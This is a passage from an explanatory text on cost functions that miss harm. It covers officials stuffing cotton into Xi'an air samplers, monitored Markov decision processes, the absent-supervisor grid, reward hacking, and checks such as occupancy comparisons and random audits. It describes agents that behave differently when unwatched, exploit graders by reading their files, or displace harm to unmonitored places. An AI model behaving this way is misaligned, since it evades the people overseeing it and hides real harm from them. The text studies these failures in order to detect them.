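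Chen, Kahn and colleagues found clearer displacement on the Yangtze, where rules were stricter in some regions than in others. Polluting activity moved toward the river's upper reaches, and the pollution then did more damage downstream. The regulation also focused on chemical oxygen demand, so officials had little incentive to reduce more harmful pollutants such as lead, mercury and phenol.

### Cotton in the air samplers of Xi'an

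Officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an altered air pollution readings instead of reducing the pollution. One of the city's 13 state-controlled air stations was in the Chang'an district. According to the case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the station collected data automatically and sent them every hour to a national centre, which published them live.

According to court documents cited in Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017), in March 2016 the director of a district environmental protection bureau told employees to slip into the monitoring stations and stuff cotton gauze into the sampling equipment, which they did several times. The gauze filtered out smog particles before they reached the instrument. Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings*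 (2018) describes a separate case in the Yanliang district, where the bureau chief used cotton balls at one site.

In June 2017 a Xi'an court sentenced seven people, including two heads of monitoring stations, to between 15 and 22 months in prison for tampering with air-quality data, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors* reports that the pollutant data led the national oversight body to suspect tampering.

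The smog neither decreased nor moved elsewhere, just as the plants in the tomato garden kept drying out. People may have been worse off than with no station at all, since anyone who checked the live readings before going outside would have seen pollution levels lower than the real ones.

### Continuous and satellite monitoring

The obvious remedy for the six-day calendar is to measure more often. At sites that measured every third day, Zou found that the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant. He estimates that daily measurement at all of the roughly 600 one-in-six sites would add about $12 million a year to a monitoring budget of $48 million. Random dates would be harder to arrange because of the fieldwork, and if EPA set them in advance, local governments might learn them. Continuous monitors have no schedule to predict,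 but on the trend Zou observed, the network for fine particles won't be fully continuous until 2035.

Automatic instruments don't help with pollution that never reaches them. The Chang'an station was automatic, but the cotton was placed ahead of its sensor. Among river stations, He and colleagues found a larger productivity gap around the automatic ones than around those where technicians did the tests by hand. They infer that officials had altered some of the manual readings, and that automation forced them to make upstream firms clean up instead. Better instruments therefore led to a real reduction in pollution upstream, but officials still had no reason to act below the station.

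After the Xi'an case, the environment ministry worked to take 1,436 air stations out of local control, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Fraud Case Raises Smog Suspicions*. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) found that cities signed other contracts with the outside firms that ran their stations, and that recorded air pollution dropped around the time of signing. City leaders aged 58 and over, who were too old for promotion, didn't respond to the reform this way. A drop around the time of signing could mean that the air was cleaner or that the firm was more willing to report low readings, and comparing the station's readings with satellite data can help show which.

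An agency that runs its own monitor can also switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021; final version 2026) tested whether monitors in the United States tended to shut down when local governments had issued air quality alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. They also assessed whether satellite measurements or estimates from nearby monitors could fill in the missing readings and so deter shutdowns.

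Satellites are harder to tamper with than a filter on a roof, but their measurements are also incomplete. The one Zou used passes over each place once a day, at 10:30 in the morning, and measures the whole column of air, not just the part that people breathe. It worked well as a check partly because nobody was trying to lower emissions for the satellite's pass. If regulators began to fine counties based on its readings, polluters could shift their emissions to the afternoon or night. Zou cites research that has already found emissions rising after sunset.

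## Treating a missing cost reading as unknown instead of zero

A county's average particle reading leaves out days when the monitor doesn't run. The warehouse log in the first section handled gaps worse, recording a cost of zero for every trip through the corridor. The absent-supervisor grid did the same for every unwatched crossing. Some recent work in reinforcement learning distinguishes a missing reading from a reading of zero. It concerns rewards, but much of it also applies to costs.

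### A reward that exists even when nobody reports it

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, split the decision problem into two processes. The environment is an ordinary Markov decision process. The monitor is a second process that determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward, and it has its own states (the owner is at home, a sensor has power), its own actions (asking for feedback, pressing a button) and its own reward, which is often a small charge for monitoring. At every step:

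1. The agent sees both states and chooses an action for each process.
2. The environment produces a reward r_e, which depends only on the environment's state and action.
3. The monitor either passes r_e on or returns ⊥, a symbol for "no reading".
4. Both states change. The monitor's next state can depend on what the agent did in the environment, for instance if it walked out of a sensor's range.

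The agent should maximize the discounted sum of r_e and the monitor's reward r_m, including every r_e it never saw.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate missing readings with a human supervisor who provides the rewards and then leaves. The agent gets no more readings, but its task is the same, because she would give the same rewards if she were still there.

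One could instead treat the owner's absence as a delay in feedback, so that a robot that spills water is punished when she comes home to a wet floor. Parisi and colleagues object that the water may dry before she returns, or the robot may learn to spill it only where she won't look. In their model, the monitor's state has no effect on the reward r_e, so what the robot learns about spills while she is at home also applies when she is out.

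In the absent-supervisor grid, the monitor's state would be whether the supervisor is present, and the agent would receive ⊥ (unknown) as the penalty for an unwatched crossing. It would estimate the penalty as 30 from watched crossings. It would then value the shortcut at 17 and the long way at 41 in every episode, so it would stop taking the shortcut when unwatched. Frye and Feige's agent also learned nothing from unwatched steps, but it needed a parent to compare its actions.

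This only works if the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the real reward or ⊥. Kazemipour and colleagues make this assumption to exclude "pathological cases", and their example is a monitor that always returns zero. The corridor log is such a monitor, so someone has to find the false zeros and replace them with ⊥ before any of these methods can help. The methods also don't cover the bucket in the tomato garden or the cotton in Xi'an's samplers, which made readings wrong rather than missing.

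### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless problems

When readings are missing, the agent can't tell apart possible worlds that differ only in the rewards it never sees. A problem is solvable if one policy is best in all of these worlds and unsolvable otherwise. A problem is hopeless if every policy is best in at least one of them, as when the agent never sees any reward.

If nobody can ever measure harm in the warehouse corridor, the robot's problem is unsolvable, because the best plan mixes routes A and B if the corridor is harmless but A and C if it does 6 units of harm per trip. Kazemipour and colleagues write that a single reward that can never be observed makes a problem unsolvable, which is slightly too strong under this definition. If the corridor's reward were 5 instead of 9, route C would be better than the corridor however much harm the corridor did, so the robot wouldn't need the reading.

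### Going to look for readings

Many learning algorithms explore by optimism. They start with high estimates for untried options and lower them after disappointing results. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails when readings are missing. An agent stands near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at that end and a large coin at the other. It sees a coin's reward only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins, so it skips the button and takes the nearer one. Because it gets no reading to correct its estimate, it does the same thing forever.

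Their method therefore separates exploring from earning reward. At each step t:

1. The agent finds the combination of state and action (counting the monitor's as well as the environment's) that it has tried least often. This is its goal, and N is the number of times it has tried it.
2. It computes log t / N.
3. If the result is above a fixed threshold, it heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

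To reach its goals, the agent learns a separate value function for each combination, using a signal that is 1 when it reaches that combination and 0 otherwise. The agent can always observe this signal, so missing rewards can't mislead its exploration. When a reward is missing, the agent substitutes an estimate based on past readings.

The agent sets out for a goal only while N is below log t divided by the threshold, so it makes only about that many trips to each combination. If a trip takes at most D steps on average, the share of time spent exploring is below

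(number of combinations) · D · (log t / threshold + 1) / t

With 100 combinations, D = 20, a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, this bound is uninformative at 10,000 steps but is about 3% after a million. The share falls toward zero, but the agent never stops trying every combination, so it converges to the best policy. This requires that the agent can get from any combination to any other, that every reward is visible in at least one monitor state, and that any reward the monitor shows is correct.

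Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling tested the method on small grids where the agent should collect a coin worth 1 and ignore coins worth 0.1. They ran each grid with all rewards visible and with five monitors that limited when the agent could see them. One monitor hid non-zero rewards half the time at random. The others required the agent to ask, push a button, find the one available expert or complete a sequence of actions, with a penalty of 0.2. They compared the method with five other exploration strategies, using 100 runs each, and only theirs found the best policy in the large majority of runs on every grid and monitor. Optimism worked best when the grid was deterministic and all rewards were visible, but it failed when non-zero rewards were hidden half the time.

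Such thorough exploration is a drawback when measuring a safety cost, because the agent has to try every combination repeatedly, including the harmful ones, and so causes harm in order to measure it.

### Giving up on a reading and assuming the worst

The 2024 method offers no guarantee when some rewards can never be observed. Kazemipour and colleagues handle that case by changing the agent's goal to finding the minimax-optimal policy, which would be best if every unobservable reward had its lowest possible value. Suppose one path leads to gold, a second to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see what the third path yields. The agent takes the gold, even if the third path leads to the chest.

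The algorithm builds a model of the environment and the monitor from averages of what the agent has seen, and plans with that model. It combines three ideas, each of which fixes a problem with the one before:

- It adds a bonus to each estimate that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so poorly known options look attractive. For the environment's reward, only tries that produced a reading count.
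- If no reading ever comes, this bonus never shrinks and the agent would keep trying. So any action with no readings at all gets the lowest possible reward instead.
- That would stop the agent from ever getting a first reading. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes for observing, in which the agent earns credit for actions that might still produce one.

In the observing episodes, the credit is the highest plausible chance of a reading after n failed tries:

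1 − e^(−β/n)

With β = 3, which sets the confidence level at 95%, the credit is 26% after 10 tries and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually stops trying. In the experiments, the number of observing episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is

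|S|·|A|·H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ)

where |S| and |A| count the states and actions, H is the longest episode and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of a reading. If readings arrive 5% of the time instead of always, the limit is 20 times higher, and they show in a simpler setting that this dependence can hardly be improved. The limit is useless as a forecast, though, because at their γ of 0.99 the factor for γ alone is ten billion. They tuned the algorithm's settings by hand.

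The main test is a grid with a chest worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and some cells whose rewards are never visible. A button turns on the monitor, which subtracts 0.2 from the reward at each step while it is on. The algorithm learned to reach the chest while avoiding the snake and the cells with hidden rewards, even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. Giving it a correct model of the monitor in advance cut the steps it needed by about 30%. The algorithm beat the 2024 method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other 5.

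The 2024 method did badly on the main grid because it kept visiting the unreadable cells. Its reward estimates start at random values, between −0.1 and 0.1 in the 2024 experiments, and the estimates for those cells were never corrected. This is close to recording a missing reading as zero. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the 2024 method would also converge to the minimax-optimal policy if its estimates started at the worst value, so the starting value matters more here than the algorithm.

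The test also favours pessimism, because the unreadable cells were actually worth −10, the lowest possible reward. If they had been harmless and on the shortest path, the same caution would have reduced the agent's reward without preventing any harm.

### Estimating the missing value from similar cases

An agent could also infer a missing reward from similar situations it has seen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a neural network to do this for a robot that waters eight plants in a 10-by-10 room. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one or 0.2 for wetting the floor. The network trains only on observed rewards, and its input leaves out the monitor's state, so it can't learn that watering is worth less when nobody is watching.

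In the first test, the robot could ask for monitoring, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. With the reward network, it came close to the best possible return and soon stopped asking. A robot that treated missing rewards as zero kept asking constantly, because it valued watering at 0 when unmonitored and 0.8 when monitored. A robot that discarded steps without a reading asked whenever it watered.

Treating missing readings as zero has the opposite effect for costs. Harm then counts only when the monitor is on, so the agent has a reason to avoid the monitor.

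In a second test, monitoring covered only the left half of the room. The problem is unsolvable by the definition above, yet the robot watered plants properly in both halves. Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure how well the network extends to the unmonitored half with a ratio:

(average squared error where rewards are hidden) / (average squared error where they are visible)

Here the ratio was 1.004. They then added cacti to the unmonitored half only, and the robot was penalized 1 for watering one. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different to it, and the ratio rose to over 2 billion.

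The paper calls this overgeneralization. The ratio is 2 billion mostly because the error in the monitored half was almost zero. Predicting +1 for a cactus worth −1 gives a squared error of only 4. A designer couldn't compute the ratio outside a simulator, because it requires the hidden rewards.

Their remedy is to train 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The algorithm repeatedly draws 10 of them and improves the policy for the one, or the five, that predict the worst results. The networks agree about familiar plants and may disagree about strange ones, so the robot avoids what they disagree about. With cacti now in both halves and five new kinds of plant only in the unmonitored one, the results per episode were:

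| Plant | Waterings, one network | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| New, coded as the reverse of a cactus | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |

The caution didn't reduce the robot's ordinary watering. But the robot still watered the reverse-cactus plant about 0.8 times per episode, and switching from the worst five networks to the single worst hardly changed that. The method also depends on the networks disagreeing, so if all 500 make the same mistake about a cactus, the robot will water it.

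### Missing costs on the three routes

In the translation to costs, every action has a true cost, and the monitor shows either that cost or ⊥. The most pessimistic default for ⊥ is the highest possible cost, and the most optimistic is zero.

Suppose the warehouse has sensors only on the floor that route A crosses. Route C then has no readings either, although nobody walks there and taking it does no harm. Suppose also that the robot can refuse a trip, which earns no reward and does no harm, and that the most harm a trip can do is 10. The limit is still an average recorded cost of 1.

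| Cost assumed for B and C | Choice | Reward | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A 25%, B 75% | 9.25 | 5.5 |
| 2 | B 50%, no trip 50% | 4.5 | 3 |
| 10 | A 25%, no trip 75% | 2.5 | 1 |

Treating a missing cost reading as zero creates the gap described in the first section. Treating it as the worst possible cost removes the gap, but the robot then refuses three trips in four. The safe plan, which uses A on 25% of trips and C on the rest, does the same harm and earns a reward of 7.

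No single default cost leads to that plan. If the robot assumes the same cost for both unread routes, it always prefers B to C because B's reward is higher. It uses the corridor if the assumed cost is at most 3.6 and only the monitored floor if it is higher.

The robot therefore needs only a little information to distinguish B from C. If it knows that C is harmless, any assumed cost above 3 for the corridor produces the safe plan, so the designer doesn't need to know that the true cost is 6. The robot could estimate the corridor's cost from the floor, where it has seen crowds lead to near-collisions. That estimate would probably be good enough here, but it could also be wrong, as it was with the cacti.

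The robot could also ask for a reading. Suppose a supervisor will ride along on request. If the harm is the same every time, she needs only one trip on each route to measure 6 for B and 0 for C. The robot then counts 6 units of harm for every corridor trip, whether or not she is there. The trial does 6 units of harm once, while assuming zero does 4.5 units more than the safe plan on every trip.

If nobody can ever measure the corridor, exploring it does harm and teaches the robot nothing. With β = 3, the robot would need 300 trips before the credit for trying fell below 1%, and those trips would do 1,800 units of harm. A designer who knows the corridor has no sensors should therefore give the robot that information in advance.

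Penalizing an agent for monitoring also needs care when the monitored quantity is a cost. In all the 2024 benchmarks, the best policy ends up with the monitor off, because the agent no longer needs it. That is fine for a robot with correct estimates. But if the corridor later gets busier, the robot has no reason to accept the penalty for a new reading, so the designer doesn't get one either.

### Safe learning with few or requested cost labels

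Most work on safe reinforcement learning doesn't address missing cost readings, because in the standard set-up, as Kushwaha and colleagues present it, the environment supplies a cost at every step. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) notes that in practice safe reinforcement learning often relies on accurate reward and cost functions and a lot of trial and error.

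Theorists who study agents with limited feedback usually assume a milder case called "bandit feedback", in which the agent sees the cost of only the actions it takes, but of all of those. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) reports that algorithms for this case can keep both lost reward and violations small relative to the length of training, while work on scarcer feedback generally has weaker guarantees. The paper itself studies the case where the limit is unknown instead of the cost.

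*TraCeS* (2025) works without being given a cost or a limit. Its agent occasionally gets a label that accepts or rejects a whole run, without showing which step was at fault. The method trains a model to give each step a credit, so that the product of the credits is the predicted probability that the run has not yet broken the constraint. If three steps have credits of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, that probability is 0.45, and most of the blame falls on the third step. The credits then serve as a cost at every step, which the usual constrained algorithms can limit. The researchers tested the method on simulated control tasks with a known cost, which they used only to generate the labels. In real use a person would supply the labels and would accept a run whose harm they couldn't see. That harm would be falsely recorded as zero, whereas an unlabelled run would be a missing reading.

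In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the labels are again for rewards, and the training procedure chooses which ones to request. A language model answers each prompt in a batch several times, and the procedure can check only a limited number of answers against the truth. It requests correct labels for the prompts that seem most informative and combines the model's own answers into a substitute label for each of the others. The experiments used three Qwen3 models on mathematics.

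Applied to harm instead of mathematics, the method would use the model's own judgment that an action was safe as the substitute label. If the model misjudged a whole class of actions in the same way every time, its answers would agree, and a method that used its limited checks only where answers disagreed would never check those actions.

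## How designers can check what a cost function covers

A cautious default for missing costs helps only if the designer knows which readings are missing. In the warehouse, the corridor's false zeros look the same in the log as true ones. Six checks, done in this order, can help her find them:

1. List the possible harms, and mark where the record includes each one.
2. Before deployment, search for plans with a high reward and almost no recorded cost, and inspect them by hand.
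3. Compare where the agent spends its time with and without the constraint.
4. Treat a very low multiplier as a warning.
5. Audit randomly chosen states that the agent has visited, using an instrument that plays no part in training.
6. Ask of each sensor whether any action changes its reading but not the harm.

### Listing the harms

Engineers have several methods of hazard analysis. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, base on the idea that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. It has four steps, shown here for the warehouse robot:

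1. Name the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that causes a loss in the worst conditions, for example "the robot is within half a metre of a person". Reversing it gives the safety constraint, which is to stay at least half a metre away.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls the robot and what feedback each controller gets.
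3. Ask how each control action could cause a hazard. The robot might fail to brake, brake when it shouldn't, brake too late, or release the brake too soon.
4. Work out why each of these could happen, for instance because a sensor is missing.

To check a cost function, the designer then marks where the record would include each hazard:

| Hazard | Floor (route A) | Corridor (route B) | Long way (route C) |
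|---|---|---|---|
| Robot within half a metre of a person | logged | not logged | no people there |
| Robot blocks a fire exit | not logged | not logged | not logged |
| Robot drops its load | logged | logged | logged |

Leveson and Thomas find missing feedback by asking what information a controller needs and what could supply it. An aircraft's brake controller needs to detect when the wheels are skidding, which it can do from wheel speeds. A log of near-collisions needs data on when a person is near the robot, but the corridor has no instrument that could provide it.

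*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the STPA method to reinforcement learning and tries it on a simulated delivery drone. One of the hazards was flying closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle. In a test with one tree and no wind, the drone reached its target on all 20 flights, but the flight paths showed that it had come too close to the tree, which the success rate did not measure. With medium wind, the success rate fell to 55%. The researchers then added wind to the training and a penalty to the reward for flying too close to obstacles, but they haven't yet published the results.

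They also concluded that the original drone was safe to deploy in conditions like those it was trained in, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. That seems too generous, because the drone broke their own separation limit in the calmest test. At 4.5 m/s it failed one flight in 20, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%.

Hazard analysis mainly requires people's time, and it can start before a design is finished. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, the hazard analysis method STPA found everything that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They developed STPA, so their comparison isn't neutral, and a method that finds more can still miss things. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their version of STPA isn't guaranteed to find every way a loss could happen.

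### Searching for plans that only look safe

An optimizer can find gaps that the list missed. In a simulator, the designer sets the budget to zero, trains an agent and looks at its best plans. Any plan with a high reward and no recorded cost either does the task safely or causes harm that the cost function doesn't measure. In the warehouse, the search would return the corridor first, with a reward of 9, and then route C, with 6. The designer could then walk both routes to see which one causes unmeasured harm.

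*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a similar routine for agents that learn in 147 training environments. Every one to three days, its developers gathered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions and ran automatic checks, such as looking for attempts to read the grader's files. If many sessions had exactly the same score, the developers suspected that a constant answer was enough to earn it. They also took the three best sessions in each environment, up to 441 per round, rebuilt the work that the grader had scored and checked what it did. This review of the best sessions would still miss an exploit that earns only a middling score.

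Developers can also train a language model to do the searching. In *PROBE* (2026), an auditor model talks to an agent that uses tools and tries to make it break a policy, while a set of verifier programs detects violations. The auditor gets a higher reward for distinct and severe violations, because a reward that only counted detections would teach it to set off the verifiers as often as possible. Training gradually gives more weight to novelty. This method can find new ways to break known rules, but it doesn't find harms that no verifier recognizes, so designers should also read sessions in which the agent did well and no verifier detected a violation.

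A search that finds no unmeasured harm is weak evidence that the cost function covers all of it. The simulator may lack the people who make the corridor dangerous. The search may also use a weaker agent than the one the designer will deploy, and such an agent may miss serious damage because, as Marklund and colleagues argued, causing it often takes skill.

### Comparing where the agent spends its time

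To look for displacement, the designer trains a second agent without the constraint and compares the share of time that each spends on every pair of state and action. This share, x(s,a) in the first section, is called the occupancy measure. In the warehouse it looks like this:

| Route | Sensors | No constraint | Constraint, corridor uncovered | Constraint, full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 100% | 25% | 25% |
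| B | no | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| C | no at first | 0% | 0% | 75% |

A shift towards places without sensors suggests displacement but doesn't prove it. The robot makes the same 75% shift away from the floor sensors whether it goes to the dangerous corridor or to the harmless route C. The designer can use the comparison to decide where to look, but she still has to find out whether the new place is harmful. The comparison also shows no shift when the agent would have gone to the uncovered place anyway.

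Real tasks have too many states to list in a table, so a designer can train a network to distinguish the states one agent visits from those the other visits. The network's output gives an estimate of the ratio between how often each agent visits a state, and the designer can inspect the states with the highest ratios.

A designer should compare the states that a new program and a trusted one lead to, as well as their actions. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a simulated program that doses insulin for people with diabetes. If its proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin, the program can give only slightly less insulin than a trusted one at each step, yet over time the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range.

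For language models, developers usually track the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, an overall measure of how far the trained model's output has moved from a reference model's. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a model can exploit a rare feature, such as a flattering tone, while barely changing the KL divergence. Two other methods look for narrower changes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a statistical test to flag individual replies that are unusual for the reference model. *IR³* (2026) compares a model before and after training and reconstructs a reward that would explain the difference, so that people can look for unintended rewards. *IR³* tested this method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models, so the reconstructed rewards could be compared with the real ones.

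Comparing agents trained with and without the constraint at least doubles the amount of training, and the designer needs several runs of each because agents trained the same way can behave differently. She also has to run the unconstrained agent in a simulator, since in the real world it would cause the harm that the constraint is meant to prevent.

### Limiting drift from a trusted policy

The designer can also use this comparison during training, by penalizing the agent for spending its time differently from a policy she already trusts. This is the method of *Correlated Proxies*. It measures the difference with the χ² divergence:

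χ² = Σ μ(s,a)² / μ₀(s,a) − 1

Here μ is the agent's occupancy measure and μ₀ is the trusted policy's. The χ² divergence is sensitive to states that the trusted policy rarely visits. Suppose the trusted policy spends 0.01% of its time in an uncovered state, the agent spends 1% of its time there, and the two policies otherwise behave alike. The KL divergence is then about 0.04, while the χ² divergence is about 0.98.

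If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r on the states and actions of the trusted policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the trusted policy, in units of its standard deviations. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.19 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

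The researchers tried this in five simulated tasks where optimizing the proxy does damage. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy, no limit | Limit on actions (KL) | Limit on states and actions (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
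| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | none |

For the language model, a whole reply counts as one action, so limiting actions is the same as limiting states. Its last two results therefore differ only in the measure of divergence. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed. Without a limit, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps to keep the highway clear, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop there for long, so the limit heavily penalized this strategy.

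These results show that the method can work, but they probably overstate how well. For each task, the table reports the limit strength that did best on the true reward, which a designer normally can't see. A limit can also prevent much of the possible improvement. In the pandemic task, training with the limit improved on the trusted policy by about 1, while training on the true reward improved on it by nearly 10.

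The guarantee also requires that the agent never go where the trusted policy never goes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that the true reward could be arbitrarily bad in such places, because the correlation does not constrain it there. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the earlier method still visited some of these places, because the network that estimated the ratios had not been trained enough to penalize them properly. Training the network longer reduced the visits considerably. It detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to recognize them.

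One method uses the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with it. It had better worst-case scores than an earlier method, though these scores exclude runs that reached states the trusted policy never visits. In one version, the designer lists the features that matter, such as infections and the strictness of a lockdown, and the method finds the worst weights for them. These weights are useful for auditing because they show which feature the agent is most likely to sacrifice. But this version doesn't guard against harms missing from the list. It did worse when the evaluation included unlisted features, while the version without a list hardly changed.

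In the warehouse, the limit would allow any harm that the trusted policy already does. If the human drivers often used the corridor, the robot could too. If they always took route A, the limit would keep the robot out of the corridor, but also off route C, which is harmless.

### Reading the multiplier

Training already logs the multiplier, so the designer only needs an expected value to compare it with. If the safest route she knows has a reward of 6, and route A has a reward of 10 and does 4 units of harm, then avoiding one unit of harm should reduce the reward by about 1, and she should expect a multiplier of about 1. If the multiplier settles at 0.25 instead, the robot has found a way to lower the recorded cost that gives up less reward.

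That way of meeting the constraint while giving up less reward may be harmless. If route C's reward were 9 and sensors covered the corridor, the multiplier would also settle at 0.25. A normal multiplier doesn't rule out a gap in coverage either. In the absent-supervisor grid, leaving half of the crossings unmeasured didn't change the multiplier.

A multiplier that never stops rising suggests a different gap, in which the agent's cost model misses harm that the real cost includes. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of costs, while the real cost sets the multiplier. The budget is 0. A safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and an unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If harm was too rare in the data, the model may predict a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent then always chooses the unsafe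 action, because its predicted penalty is 0 however large the multiplier is. The real cost exceeds the budget each round, so the multiplier rises by the same amount each time without changing what the agent does.

### Auditing visited states at random

A random audit can estimate how much harm the record misses. The designer picks n moments at random from the agent's log, each from a different trip, and checks them with an instrument that training never uses, such as a person watching separate video footage. If a share p of all moments involves harm, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

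p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Audits, all clean | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

If one of the 300 audits does find harm, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

Common harms take few audits to find this way. The warehouse robot uses the corridor on three trips out of four, so ten random trips would almost certainly include it. Rare harms take many more, because showing that a harm occurs in fewer than one moment in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean audits. The designer can reduce the number by sampling only where the record has gaps. If the agent spends 5% of its time in uncovered states, 300 clean audits there bound the harm at 1% of that time, or 0.05% of all time. Sampling from the whole log would take 6,000 clean audits to show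 the same.

The bound assumes that the instrument detects every harm in the moments it checks. If it detects only half, the bound doubles. The bound also measures how often harm occurs, not how severe it is, so a 1% bound is reassuring for scratched boxes but not for injuries. The choice of moments also has to be unpredictable, which gives audits some of the deterrent effect of randomized inspections.

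An audit that finds harm also measures coverage directly. If auditors find 20 harms and the recorded cost included 8 of them, coverage is about 40%. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar figure for a learned cost model in a simulated maze. The model recognized 20% to 30% of hazardous states after 30,000 steps of practice and took about 500,000 steps to become competent. However, the researchers scored it on data from random exploration, and coverage matters most in the states a trained agent visits, which are different.

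*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, argues for keeping an audit separate from the reward, because the reward goes up when a model exploits a flaw in it and so can't reveal the problem. Saved logs also let developers ask new questions about old runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise advises developers to log real measures of the task alongside the reward. In one of its examples, a drone rewarded for serving users on the ground hovers near them until its battery is dangerously low.

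A measurement that is too expensive to use throughout training may be affordable for an audit of a small sample. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trained a language model with a reward pipeline that cost about $3,818 for the first 300 steps. It estimated that using a stronger outside model with web search for the same steps would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees alone, because that model would have had to judge nearly 10 million samples. At the same price per sample, searches for a random 300 of them would cost $10.50.

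### Why an audit stops being independent

Developers naturally want to use what an audit finds, as Senczyszyn and colleagues did when they added a penalty for flying too close to trees. Once the penalty is added, the drone trains to satisfy that measure, so a good score on it is weaker evidence of safety. The tampering detector in REALab failed in this way once an agent had trained against it.

The same problem can arise even if the agent learns nothing, when the designer retrains after each bad audit and stops at the first clean one. Suppose the true rate of harm is 1% and retraining doesn't change it. An audit of 300 moments then has about a 5% chance of coming out clean by luck, and the chance that at least one of ten such audits is clean is about 40%. If the designer expects to run up to ten audits, she can allow each a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%. The 3 in the formula then becomes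 about 5.3, so she needs 530 clean moments to show that the rate is below 1%.

A designer can use what an audit finds to extend the cost function, then run the next audit on new samples, preferably with a different instrument. The old instrument becomes part of training and stays useful there. *PROBE* keeps a similar separation by setting the weights of the auditor's reward from training diagnostics and never from the auditor's coverage of the held-out test. *Features as Rewards* describes checking more than 500 random examples by hand over the course of the project, mainly to find faults in the pipeline. That is a sensible use of checks, but a designer would need a fresh sample to estimate how many faults remain.

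Keeping the audit measurement independent of training takes ongoing work, since somebody has to maintain an instrument that never improves the agent directly. Designers will always be under pressure to use good measurements in training, and each time they do, they need a new one for the audit.

### Testing what can move each sensor

The designer should ask, for each sensor that feeds the cost, whether any action changes the reading without changing the harm. She can check the control actions in the STPA diagram one at a time. In a simulator, she can also log both the reading and the true harm and look for actions after which they diverge.

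The Mars Polar Lander shows why a designer's check should include actions that have nothing to do with tampering. Leveson and Thomas explain that the lander's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensitive sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also set off these sensors. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements didn't include it, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

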